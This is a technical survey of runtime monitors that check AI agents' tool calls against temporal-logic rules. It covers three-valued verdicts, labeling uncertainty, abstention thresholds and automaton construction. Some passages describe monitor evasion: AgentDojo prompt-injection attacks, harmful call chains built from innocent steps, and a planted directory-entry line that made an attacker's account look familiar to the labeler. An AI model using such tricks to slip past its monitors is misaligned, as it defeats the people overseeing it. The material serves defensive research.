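# Three-valued and inconclusive verdicts for AI agent monitors when a tool call cannot be labeled

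## Agent runs, labels and temporal rules

Runtime verification checks a system against formal rules while the system runs. Engineers developed it for safety-critical software and business processes, and researchers have recently applied it to AI agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools. A monitor is a program that reads the record of an agent's actions, compares it with a rule such as "no customer data leaves before a person approves", and returns a verdict of satisfied, violated or inconclusive. A verdict can be inconclusive because the run is not over and later actions could still settle it, or because nobody could identify a past action, in which case waiting may not help.

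Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a tool-calling agent as a language model that can invoke any tool on a list by generating a tool call. The call is text that names the tool and gives its arguments. Surrounding software parses the text, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates its next step. Since the tools can change databases and file systems, a bad call can do real damage.

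Most defences that ship with such agents look at one call at a time. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a typical rule denies a payment above some amount, or asks the user before any deletion, and checks at most a flag from earlier in the session. Such rules miss policies about the sequence of calls. Kamath and colleagues give a case from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, in which a user asks to return a digital camera and supplies an order number. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the user's identity before doing anything else. The agent looked up the order at once and disclosed its details, even though a guardrail model was checking its output against the policy. The same lookup would have been fine one step later, after an identity check.

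Such lapses were common in their tests. With the policies in their prompts but no guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 77.4% conformance and GPT-5 83.7%. Both reached 100% when Agent-C, the researchers' own system, checked every proposed call against the calls before it. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

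### From tool calls to labels

A monitor that checks rules about the order of tool calls needs a record of the run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step as the tool's name, its arguments, its result, and the step's position in the run. The sequence of these records is the trace, with one position per call.

Rules are written in terms of yes-or-no facts about calls, not the raw calls themselves. Each such fact is an atomic proposition, such as "this call issues a refund" or "this call sends customer data outside the company". When the agent proposes or makes a call, the labeler decides which propositions hold and assigns each one a value. The monitor then combines these values with the earlier ones under each rule to produce a verdict. An auditor can run this process over old logs. A gatekeeper, such as Agent-C or AgentLTL, runs it before each call takes effect, so it can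 stop a violating call. In AgentLTL, each rule has a severity level that determines the response to a violation, from logging it to blocking the call.

Labelers vary widely in reliability. In AgentLTL, ordinary code assigns the labels, for instance by checking whether the agent called the search tool with a given argument, which leaves little room for doubt. When facts are expressed in natural language, a language model usually does the labeling. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system in which a labeler model turns the task description and some tool outputs into formal events, which the system then checks against temporal rules.

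*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the usual mathematical form of labeling. A labeling function L takes the whole run so far, because one message may reveal only part of what matters, and returns the set of propositions that hold at the current step. Any proposition absent from the set counts as false. If a labeler cannot decide whether data left the company and omits that proposition, the monitor therefore treats the data as not having left. The paper mentions labelers that return scores or other symbols, but its monitor uses the two-valued kind.

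### The temporal operators

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL) to state rules about order exactly. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL combines the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies" with operators that refer to later positions in the trace. In the table, p and q stand for any formulas, and the last column shows when each formula holds at call i.

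| Operator | Plain reading | Exact condition at call i |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p holds at the next call | p holds at call i + 1 |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later call | p holds at some call j ≥ i |
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later call | p holds at every call j ≥ i |
| p until q | q comes sooner or later, and p holds at every call before it | q holds at some call j ≥ i, and p holds at every call k with i ≤ k < j |
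| p W q (weak until) | p holds at every call before q comes, and q need never come | p until q, or G p |

The other operators, except "next", can be defined using "until": F p is the same as "true until p", and G p is the same as "not F not p". Textbooks abbreviate "until" to U, but here U stands for the label *unknown*. F has two meanings here: "eventually" inside a formula and *false* in a table of labels.

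LTL formulas are evaluated over infinite traces. A monitor has only the calls made so far, so it often cannot decide whether a rule holds while a run is unfinished.

### A support agent with three rules

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent and its monitor tracks five propositions:

- d: this call deletes a customer record
- e: this call sends customer data outside the company
- a: this call records that a person has approved sending
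- r: this call issues a refund
- l: this call logs a refund

The company has three rules:

- R1 = G not d. The agent never deletes a customer record.
- R2 = (not e) W a. No customer data goes outside before a person approves.
- R3 = G(r implies F l). After every refund a log entry follows, at the same call or later.

The agent then makes six calls, which the labeler marks true (T), false (F) or unknown (U).

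| Call | What the agent does | d | e | a | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads a customer's account | F | F | F | F | F |
| 2 | sends a customer file to an address of unclear ownership | F | U | F | F | F |
| 3 | records a person's approval | F | F | T | F | F |
| 4 | sends a customer file outside | F | T | F | F | F |
| 5 | issues a refund | F | F | F | T | F |
| 6 | logs the refund | F | F | F | F | T |

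R1 is the simplest. Nothing in these six calls breaks it, and a single deletion later on would break it for good.

R3 differs because no unfinished run can violate it. After call 5 the agent must make a log entry. It does so at call 6, but if it hadn't, it could still have done so later. Elkoussy and Perez use a rule of the same form, which requires every search to eventually lead to a citation. Their system cannot establish that such a rule has been violated while the agent is running, so it checks the rule on the finished trace. MENTOR gets around this by treating the end of the interaction as a tool call, "done", and blocking that call while the task is incomplete. An agent with an unlogged refund would then be unable to finish.

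R2 uses weak until because ordinary "until" would require an approval at some point, so an agent that never sent anything and never asked for approval would violate the rule. Once a person has approved, R2 places no limit on later sending, so the approval at call 3 covers call 4 and every file after that. A company that wanted a separate approval for each file would need a different rule.

The file in call 2 contains customer data, but the labeler cannot determine who owns the address. If an outsider owns it, the agent broke R2 at call 2, and the approval at call 3 came too late. If the company owns it, the agent had not broken R2 before the approval and cannot break it afterward. R1 and R3 do not mention e, so the missing label does not affect them.

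### TRAC: language models label, rewriting does the rest

Alamdari and colleagues built a working system along these lines, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). A language model or any other labeler determines which propositions hold at each step, and a short algorithm does all the temporal reasoning.

The algorithm is progression, a method of rewriting formulas. At each step it takes the current rule and the current labels and produces a new formula, the residual, which states what the rest of the trace must do for the original rule to hold. Write prg(φ) for the result of progressing φ through one call. The main clauses are:

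- prg(p) = True if the labeler lists the proposition p at this call, and False otherwise
- prg(G φ) = prg(φ) and G φ
- prg(F φ) = prg(φ) or F φ
- prg(φ until ψ) = prg(ψ) or (prg(φ) and (φ until ψ))

The clause for weak until is the same as the last one, with W in place of "until". TRAC keeps negation, "and" and "or" as they are and rewrites the formulas inside them. It returns "satisfied" if the residual simplifies to True, "violated" if it simplifies to False, and the third verdict, "not violated or satisfied yet", otherwise.

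R3 is an example of this rewriting. Calls 1 to 4 issue no refund, so R3 does not change. At call 5, r is true and l is false, so the residual becomes "F l and R3", which means that a log entry must eventually follow and that the rule still applies to later refunds. Call 6 adds the log entry, so F l becomes True and only R3 remains.

Call 1 leaves R2 unchanged. If e is true at call 2, the formula becomes "False or (False and R2)", which is False. If e is false, it becomes "False or (True and R2)", which is R2 again, and call 3 then makes it True. Progression has no clause for a missing label, so someone has to choose a value for e before the algorithm can continue.

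Runtime monitors more often compile a rule into an automaton, a fixed table of states and transitions. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression because the rules stay readable. TRAC can identify the rule that failed and list the steps that led there, and a user can add a rule mid-run without recompiling anything. A small drawback is that progression occasionally returns the third verdict when the answer is already certain. For example, "G e or F not e" is true of any trace, since either e holds at every call or at some call it does not. But as long as e keeps holding, plain progression returns the same formula and never reduces it to True. Alamdari and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such cases seldom occur in real specifications.

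### How TRAC compares with a language model as judge

An alternative to TRAC is to give a language model the log and the rules in English and ask it to list the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language-model judges of this kind in three simulated environments: a logistics problem in which a truck delivers 20 packages (IPC-Trucks), a text game about cooking (TextWorld), and a text world of school science, with a task about using a thermometer (ScienceWorld). Several language-model agents produced the logs under rules such as "package 3 should be delivered before package 2" or "if you open a door, go through it at the next step". The judges received the log and rules alone, the log and rules with examples of compliance and violation for each rule, or all of these plus the correct labels for every step. The version of TRAC tested used a language model as labeler and reset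 a rule after each definite verdict so that it could catch repeated violations.

TRAC had the highest F1 score over 40 runs in all three environments. F1 combines the share of reported cases that were real with the share of real cases that the method reported. TRAC with a small labeling model scored higher than the largest models judging alone, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving judges the correct labels did not reliably raise their scores. These judges had every relevant fact and still made mistakes, so the difficulty lay largely in reasoning about order.

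The design favors TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself, running on perfect labels from hand-written code. Wherever the English wording of a rule differed in meaning from its LTL version, any resulting disagreement counted as the judge's error. In a further experiment that partly addresses this concern, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial traces of animals, shapes and colors and asked models only whether a complete trace satisfied a constraint, such as "A happens and at some later step B happens". Smaller models began to make mistakes when about 10 steps separated A from B, and fell to nearly chance as the distance grew towards 1,000. The strongest models handled that constraint but declined in a similar way on a more complex one with many branches. Progression makes no mistakes of this kind at any distance, provided the labels are right. The models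 in the audit comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well narrow TRAC's lead.

TRAC can also intervene during a run. One version samples possible continuations, estimates the risk of a violation within the next three steps, and acts when the risk passes a threshold. It may generate five candidate outputs and keep the one with the fewest predicted violations, add the rule at risk to the agent's prompt, or pass the step to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules. At least one of these measures lowered the violation rate in every pairing of model and environment, without much loss in task performance.

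### What the labels have to be like

All of this depends on the labels, and the appendix to *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* reports how accurate they were. In ScienceWorld, all six labeling models scored 0.98 or 0.99. In TextWorld, five of them did, and the smallest, Qwen-7B, scored 0.87. In IPC-Trucks, every model scored between 0.77 and 0.79. Alamdari and colleagues call language models "very effective" at labeling, which is fair for the first two environments but hard to accept for the third, where more than one label in five was wrong. Oddly, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.78 there, barely above Qwen-7B's 0.77. Perhaps the text of an action did not contain enough information to label it, since some of the truck rules depend on whether a loading area is free, and that depends on earlier actions.

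The support agent's six calls need 30 labels. Even if each label were right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, all 30 would be right only about 55% of the time. Many wrong labels would not matter, because no rule depends on them at that moment, but a wrong e at call 2 would.

TRAC's soundness theorem guarantees that if TRAC returns "violated", no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, and if it returns "satisfied", no continuation can violate it. The theorem assumes a perfect labeling function, one that never assigns an incorrect proposition or leaves out a relevant one. In the experiments, the labeler is prompted to say whether an action satisfies a proposition "or not", with no third option.

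That premise fails for call 2. If the labeler lists e, TRAC immediately reports a violation of R2, though the supposed leak may have gone to one of the company's own addresses. If the labeler omits e, TRAC reports at call 3 that R2 is permanently satisfied, though a customer's file may already have reached someone outside the company. Both verdicts are definite, but the evidence supports neither. What verdict should a monitor return when its labeler cannot tell whether a label applies?

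## Why a labeler returns "unknown"

At call 2 the labeler marked e as unknown because nothing in the log showed who owned the address. Missing evidence is one of four common reasons for an unknown label. A labeler may also have the evidence but remain nearly undecided, for instance if the address belongs to a contractor who works inside the company. It may fail outright, by timing out or returning text the monitor cannot parse. Or the monitor may use several labelers and get conflicting answers. All four produce the same U but need different fixes, so storing the reason beside the label is useful.

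Current systems often use the same label for hard cases and missing information. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a guardrail model that receives a tool call with its arguments and must reply SAFE, UNCERTAIN or UNSAFE. An UNCERTAIN reply sends the call to a further check of whether the user's intent or an injected instruction caused the call. The guardrail sees at most 500 characters of the task's context, so it may reply UNCERTAIN because the case is hard or because the software cut off a fact it needed.

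Outright failure is the easiest cause of an "unknown" to detect. Li, Miao and colleagues gave 5,172 judging tasks to each of 15 language-model judges in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) and checked whether every reply had the required form. GPT-6 Astra failed once and Qwen3.6 27B failed 174 times, partly because of rate limits. Such a failure gives no information about the tool call. A sample policy in *SafeCoEvo* (2026) likewise treats an unknown from a safety guard as "not proof of safety or proof of risk".

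Missing evidence is harder to detect, but a monitor can test for it before asking for a judgment. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, did this for a simulated agent that manages inventory and is not a language model. Their verifier looked for faults in 24 parts of the agent's policy at three levels of demand, or 72 combinations. It assessed a combination only if the agent had used that part of its policy often enough to leave evidence. That left 55 combinations to assess, and the verifier abstained on the other 17. Zhu and Chang treat those abstentions as results and warn against replacing them with estimates. For call 2, the equivalent would be a few lines of code that check whether the log records the recipient's owner.

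### When there was nothing to check

Call 1 reads an account and sends nothing, so e is false even though the labeler has no recipient to examine. If the labeler returned U whenever there was nothing to check, the real unknowns would be hard to find.

*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) sets very strict limits on when a check may return an inconclusive verdict. In the systems it studies, an agent attempts a task and a separate check, the gate, decides whether the work is done. The gate returns PASS if its condition holds, REJECT if it does not, and INCAPACITY if it cannot evaluate the condition. It may return INCAPACITY only if the gate was invoked incorrectly or if a file that the agent was never allowed to write, such as the gate's reference data, is missing or unreadable. An empty or malformed file from the agent is not grounds for INCAPACITY.

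Suppose a gate finds a file that will not parse. If the agent wrote the file, the gate returns REJECT and the agent gets another attempt. If the file is the gate's own reference data, no retry can help, so the gate returns INCAPACITY and the run stops. The gate can distinguish the two failures even when they are identical byte for byte, because the system's author listed the protected files before the run.

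Bhardwaj and colleagues found that 24 of their checkers had wrongly reported incapacity when the agent's output was empty or malformed, which ended runs that the agent might have rescued. The same mistake affected their measurements. In a test with 233 deliberately altered outputs, 84 were counted as "not judged" and left out of the error rate, which made the rate look better. Discarding unknown labels would inflate a monitor's accuracy figures in the same way.

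They also found 47 gates in their catalogue with the opposite fault, where a check passes because the thing it should examine is absent. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from its own list of references, so it never examined a fabricated case from a series of law reports that did not appear in that list.

Their scheme only partly applies to labels. The proof that exactly one of the three verdicts always applies assumes that the gate terminates, so it doesn't cover timeouts. The gates are also deterministic code, so the scheme has no verdict for a model that has read everything and is still only 60% confident. At call 2, INCAPACITY would fit if the company's address directory had failed to load. If the directory had loaded but didn't list the address, a gate could definitely answer that the address is not listed. A company could base its rule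 on whether the address is listed instead of on e. That would remove this unknown, but the rule would treat some of the company's own unlisted addresses as foreign.

### Turning a probability into T, F or U

If the labeler returns a probability p that a proposition is true, the monitor's designer sets two thresholds to define low confidence. The monitor records F when p is below the lower threshold, T when p is above the upper one, and U when p is between them.

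Where the thresholds belong depends on what mistakes cost. Li and colleagues trace the reasoning to work by Chow in 1970. Let A be the cost of a false alarm (labeling a false proposition true), M the cost of a miss (labeling a true proposition false), and Q the cost of abstaining, for example a question to a person. The expected costs are:

- label T: (1 − p) × A
- label F: p × M
- label U: Q

Chow's rule is to answer T or F only if the lower of their expected losses is less than Q. The labeler should therefore return T when p > 1 − Q/A, F when p < Q/M, and U otherwise.

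Suppose a false alarm about call 2 has a loss of A = 10, a missed leak M = 100 and a question Q = 2. The labeler should abstain when the probability of an outside recipient is between the lower threshold, 2/100 = 0.02, and the upper threshold, 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. At a probability of 0.3, the expected loss is 7 for T, 30 for F and 2 for U. A labeler that had to answer and chose the likelier value would return F, which has the highest expected loss of the three. Once Q exceeds A × M / (A + M), about 9 here, the labeler should never abstain, because T or F always has a lower expected loss.

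When both errors are equally bad, the rule reduces to a single threshold on confidence, the probability of the more likely value. If an error is ten times as bad as a question, the labeler should answer only when its confidence is above 0.9. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 0.8.

In practice the ratio is usually a guess. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, found no empirical estimate for legal research, so he or she tried ratios of 1, 5 and 10 to weigh wrong legal citations against unnecessary reviews. The ratio is harder to set for a monitor because the harm from a wrong label depends on whether it changes the verdict on a rule. The formula also assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of propositions given a probability of 0.8 are true.

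### Coverage and the error rate among answers

When a labeler can abstain, its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. A labeler that answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong has 80% coverage and a 5% selective error rate. Neither figure means much alone, since a labeler can reach a very low error rate by answering almost nothing.

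Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, choose the threshold to meet a target error rate. Using cases with known answers, they count how many the judge would answer at each possible threshold and how many of those answers would be wrong. From these counts they compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate, and they keep the loosest threshold whose bound stays within the target. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, it must answer at least 59 of these cases to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is at most 5%.

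Their judges assessed answers to factual questions. An unsure judge searched the web and tried again, abstaining only if it was still unsure. With a permitted error rate of 20%, the search raised one small model's coverage on a set of real search-engine questions from 7% to 82%. In 14–29% of cases, however, the search left the judge less certain. The results still suggest looking up who registered the address's domain before returning U for call 2.

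Coverage falls sharply as the permitted error rate is lowered. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen3-14B covered 86% of cases when the permitted error rate was 20%, 26% when it was 10%, and only 2% when it was 5%. Qwen3-14B is a small model, and stronger ones would presumably do better. But a 20% error rate would hardly be acceptable for a monitor that needs 30 labels for six calls.

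### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another way to set the threshold. Its output is a set of possible values, built so that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%. For a yes-or-no proposition it works as follows:

1. Collect n past calls with known correct labels. Give each call a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the labeler assigned to the correct value.
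2. Choose a permitted miss rate α. Sort the scores from low to high and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new call, keep each value, T or F, to which the labeler gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 past calls and α = 0.1, q is the 90th score. If q is 0.7, the monitor keeps every value with a probability of at least 0.3. If the labeler gives e a 0.9 probability of being true, the monitor keeps only T. At 0.6, it keeps both T and F and treats the set as U. If q is below 0.5, the set can be empty, and the monitor should treat that as U too.

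Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the correct value with probability at least 1 − α, however bad the labeler's probabilities are. (The conformal literature calls this probability "coverage", but here coverage means only the share of cases answered.) The guarantee does not keep the error rate among definite labels below α, because a set with both values always contains the correct one. Suppose 60 of 100 calls produce both values and 40 produce a single value. With α = 0.1, ten sets could be wrong, and all ten could be among the 40 definite labels, which would make the selective error rate 25%.

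The guarantee also rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the past calls and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Calls within one agent run violate this assumption because each call depends on the results of earlier ones. An ambiguous address that appears once is also likely to appear again, so errors cluster. An attacker may steer the agent toward the calls that the labeler handles badly. Treating the whole run as the unit is more defensible. Each past run then gets the worst score of any of its calls, and the guarantee covers all the labels in a new run together, but the labeler returns "unknown" more often. The guarantee still fails if the company changes the agent's model or tools after calibration.

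Badshah and colleagues make the stronger assumption that cases are independent draws from one distribution, and they tested one way it might fail. They repeated their web searches about three months later, when many of the top results had changed, and the old thresholds still kept errors within the target. Moving a threshold to a different kind of task is harder. Li and colleagues had a cheap judge pass cases below a confidence threshold to GPT-6 Astra, and looked for the threshold that would keep accuracy within half a point of GPT-6 Astra's. On one benchmark the cheap judge could decide every case itself, but on another it needed a threshold of 0.99 and passed on 90% of the cases. A threshold for tool-call labels therefore has to come from labeled tool calls, preferably the company's own.

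### Verify-and-refute labeling

A single probability cannot distinguish a labeler with no evidence from one with strong evidence on both sides. *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases by asking a language model both whether it can verify each claim and whether it can refute it. The idea comes from the logician Nuel Belnap, who in the 1970s described how a computer might reason from incomplete or contradictory information.

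| Can verify | Can refute | Result | Label for a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | T |
| no | yes | false | F |
| no | no | neither | U |
| yes | yes | both | U |

Each question also has a third outcome for replies that time out or ignore the required format, so the method separates labeler failures too. A result of "neither" suggests that the labeler needs more evidence, while "both" suggests that the evidence conflicts or the model is inconsistent, so more of the same evidence may not help.

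Allen and colleagues tested the two-question method with six models on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two factual benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA, taking a majority vote over repeated samples for each question. They compared it with asking the same models directly whether an answer was true or false. On SimpleQA, the two-question method raised the larger models' F1 score from 0.657 to 0.736 but reduced coverage from 100% to 58%. Results on GPQA were similar. The two-question method used about twice as many tokens and took nearly three times as long.

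The gain is modest for so many abstentions. The baseline answered everything, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a plain confidence threshold with the same coverage would have done as well. "Both" abstentions made up about 30% of all results, while "neither" abstentions made up 11% among the larger models and 20% among the smaller ones. These 2024 and 2025 models therefore produced contradictory answers more often than answers indicating a lack of knowledge. None of the replies fell into the third outcome.

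### How well confidence tracks correctness

Every threshold above depends on a labeler being less confident when it is wrong. The 2026 measurements of this are mixed, and most concern judgments of text, so they are only indirect evidence about tool-call labels.

Li and colleagues counted how many of each judge's errors came with a stated confidence of 0.9 or more. On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, math and code, 25% of GPT-6 Astra's errors did, compared with 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 12% of those by Jev, a cheap model that returns a probability for each option and no text. Flagging verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would have caught most errors by GPT-6 Astra and Jev, but missed most of Gemini's. The chance that a randomly chosen error on JudgeBench had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct answer was 0.91 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.75 for Jev, where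 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

Some judges' confidence gives almost no indication of whether their answers are right. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined models that decide whether a document is relevant to a search. In yes-or-no judgments, every model's average confidence was above 95% for both its right and its wrong answers.

A judge's confidence is least reliable when evidence is missing. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether long answers contained made-up claims and gave them nothing to check the answers against. The judges agreed with human labels only 54–56% of the time, while their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. Jev's confidence did not distinguish its errors from its correct answers at all.

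Demir deliberately removed evidence in an experiment using 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing an earlier case. Models had to choose from a list the holding (a court's ruling on a point of law) that the passage cited the earlier case for. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right choice was "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked a holding for 38–86% of these passages. Jev did so for 30%, but it also chose "none of these" for 26% of the passages where the correct holding was listed, compared with less than 8% for every text-generating model.

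A labeler at call 2 has much the same problem. If the log does not record who owns the address, a language model may well infer an owner from the spelling of the domain and report 95% confidence. A confidence threshold would accept that label. This is a strong reason to test for missing evidence separately, as Zhu and Chang did.

### Labelers that disagree

A monitor can also ask several labelers and return U when they disagree. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) tested this with a panel of votes predicting which of two designs would win a commercial test. Abstaining on narrow votes cut coverage to 49% and raised kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.141 to 0.294. Requiring unanimity cut coverage to 25% without raising kappa further. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and even a kappa of 0.294 is low.

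Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The ten therefore provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, using the standard formula for equally correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / 2.89. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one model made 84 errors with high confidence, and a jury of three other models gave the same wrong answer in 73 of them. A panel like that would return a definite but wrong label in cases where a U would be most useful.

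A single labeler can also be inconsistent. According to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places. A proposition about a tool call has no order to swap, but its wording can vary. Jev changed 4 of 48 decisions when Li and colleagues paraphrased the instructions. Asking again in different words therefore tests a label's consistency with only one extra query, and a label that changes should become U.

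### Is a missing approval false or unknown?

R2 depends on approvals, and existing logs rarely contain them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replayed recorded runs from three benchmarks through MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal rules about events and the data they carry. AgentDojo records agents under attack from instructions planted in emails and web pages. STAC contains 483 chains of individually harmless calls that end in a harmful one, and R-Judge contains 571 agent records labeled safe or unsafe. The five rules MonPoly checked closely resembled R2. Each required an approval before some type of risky action, such as deleting, paying or sending data out.

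The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of its harmless runs. They flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains. In R-Judge, they flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, because much of the harm there is in the content of the text. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, while 6 STAC chains and 2 R-Judge records did. Because approval was nearly always false, the rules effectively flagged every risky action, as a list of keywords would have done.

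Whether "false" was the right label depends on how each log was produced. An AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, which sets the task, so the user has no chance to approve a proposed action and "false" is correct. The problem is the rule, because no risky action in such a run could satisfy it unless the original request counts as approval.

None of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval, so a labeler that reads only tool names would mark approval false in every run. That label would be wrong in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%), where the user gave explicit permission in conversation before the agent changed any data. In STAC, searching the users' messages raised the number of chains with approval language from 6 to as many as 70, but the approval came before the harmful step in only 3.

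A labeler can correctly treat a missing approval record as "false" only if the log would have recorded any approval and the labeler looked in the right place. Database theorists call the assumption that unrecorded facts are false the closed-world assumption. Where people may approve a transfer by phone or in a chat that the monitor does not read, the labeler should return U. If approval were unknown throughout the AgentDojo runs, however, the monitor could no longer report a violation in either the attacks or the harmless runs, and both groups would become inconclusive.

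Better evidence can sometimes replace the missing approval. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a narrower rule flagged a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier data. It flagged 24% of harmless runs, down from 44%, and caught 70% of successful attacks, down from 79%. But the labeler checked for earlier appearances in text that an attacker could write. One planted line, formatted like a directory entry, made the attacker's account look familiar in 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged, so the labeler gave those runs a definite but wrong label. When the labeler accepted a recipient only from the response to a lookup the agent had made, every planted line in the test failed. This would not stop an attacker who controls the lookup tool.

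## Inconclusive verdicts on an unfinished run: LTL3 and RV-LTL

Even if every tool call is labeled correctly, a monitor may be unable to reach a final verdict while the run is unfinished. For now, we assume that every label is known and correct, so the only unknown is how the run will continue.

LTL assigns true or false to infinite traces. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, set out what a monitor should report about the finite beginning of such a trace. Their logic, LTL3, uses ordinary LTL formulas and changes only the verdict. If u is the trace so far and φ is the rule, the verdict is:

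- satisfied, if φ holds on every infinite trace that begins with u
- violated, if φ holds on no infinite trace that begins with u
- inconclusive, otherwise

TRAC's three verdicts follow this definition, which Alamdari and colleagues adopted unchanged. The continuations include every possible sequence of labels, however implausible. An agent that has gone a year without deleting a record might delete one at its next call, so the verdict on R1 stays inconclusive. Because LTL3 considers every continuation, it needs no model of the agent, but an inconclusive verdict doesn't indicate how likely a violation is.

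Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would mislead people. If a monitor for R2 could report only "violated" or "not violated", it would report "not violated" both after call 1, when the agent could still leak a file, and after the approval at call 3, when the agent could no longer break the rule.

### Good and bad prefixes

The definition of LTL3 uses two terms from earlier work by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. A finite trace is a bad prefix of a rule if every continuation violates the rule, and a good prefix if every continuation satisfies it. LTL3 returns "violated" on bad prefixes, "satisfied" on good ones and "inconclusive" on all others.

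If call 2 sends data to an outsider, calls 1 and 2 form a bad prefix of R2. If it does not, calls 1 to 3 form a good prefix. Extending a prefix that is already good or bad does not change its status, so a definite verdict never changes and the monitor can stop checking that rule.

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) treats "inconclusive" as a placeholder for a missing answer rather than a third truth value. Every infinite trace either satisfies a rule or violates it, and "inconclusive" means only that the calls so far do not determine which.

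### Building the monitor

A monitor cannot try infinitely many continuations one by one. Bauer and colleagues avoid this by compiling each rule, before the run starts, into a finite machine that has a verdict attached to each state:

1. Take the rule and its negation.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton. This is a finite set of states joined by transitions, some of them marked as accepting, and it accepts an infinite trace if some path for that trace visits accepting states infinitely often.
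3. For every state of both automata, check whether the automaton would accept any infinite trace at all if it started there. This is the emptiness check.
4. Turn both into automata for finite traces by making the accepting states exactly those that passed the check. The rule's automaton now accepts u if some continuation of u satisfies the rule, and the other accepts u if some continuation violates it.
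5. Make both deterministic, so that each trace leads to exactly one state. The standard method treats the set of all states that the automaton could be in as a single state.
6. Run the two side by side as one product machine. If the rule's automaton rejects u, the verdict is "violated". If the negation's automaton rejects u, it is "satisfied". If both accept, it is "inconclusive". Finally, merge any states that behave identically.

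Both automata cannot reject the same trace, because every continuation satisfies either the rule or its negation.

The automaton for R2 needs two states. It stays in the first while calls neither send data nor record an approval. An approval takes it to the second, where it accepts anything. If a call sends data in the first state without recording an approval, the automaton has no transition and rejects. The automaton for "not R2" swaps these two outcomes, so an unapproved sending call takes it to its second state and an approval leaves it without a transition. All four states pass the emptiness check, and the product machine has three states.

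| State | Verdict | If a is true | If e is true and a is false | If both are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | inconclusive | go to done | go to broken | stay in waiting |
| done | satisfied | stay | stay | stay |
| broken | violated | stay | stay | stay |

The machine starts in waiting, and it stays in done or broken once it gets there. If one call both sends data and records an approval, the machine goes to done, because R2 restricts only the calls before the approval.

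Bauer and colleagues draw the same machine for a rule about C++ programs, "no new thread until initialization has finished". Their rule uses ordinary "until" where R2 uses weak until, but the two operators differ only on an infinite trace in which neither event ever occurs. No finite prefix can show that neither event will ever occur, so both operators give the same LTL3 machine. *LTL3 Tools*, a free program based on this method, turns a formula into a colored diagram of its monitor. Its input language has no weak until, but because the machines are identical, R2 can be entered as "(! e) U a".

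The emptiness check makes no difference for R2, but it does when two requirements conflict. Suppose the company combines R3 with a new rule that nobody may write to the refund log once it is closed. The agent closes the log and then issues a refund without logging it. R3 now requires a log entry and the new rule forbids one, so no continuation can satisfy both. The automaton for the combined rule can still follow transitions forever, as long as nobody writes to the log, but it will never accept. The emptiness check identifies such states before the run, so the monitor returns "violated" at the refund. Plain progression would remain inconclusive, because it would keep both requirements in the residual without detecting the contradiction.

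Two separate monitors would also miss the problem. After that refund, R3 and the rule about the closed log are each inconclusive on their own, though their combination is already violated. In general, a monitor cannot compute the LTL3 verdict on a compound rule from the verdicts on its parts. Bauer and colleagues concluded that nobody could define LTL3 step by step along the structure of a formula. Amjad and colleagues have since done so by attaching to each part the full set of traces that settle it, instead of a single verdict, and their proofs are checked by computer.

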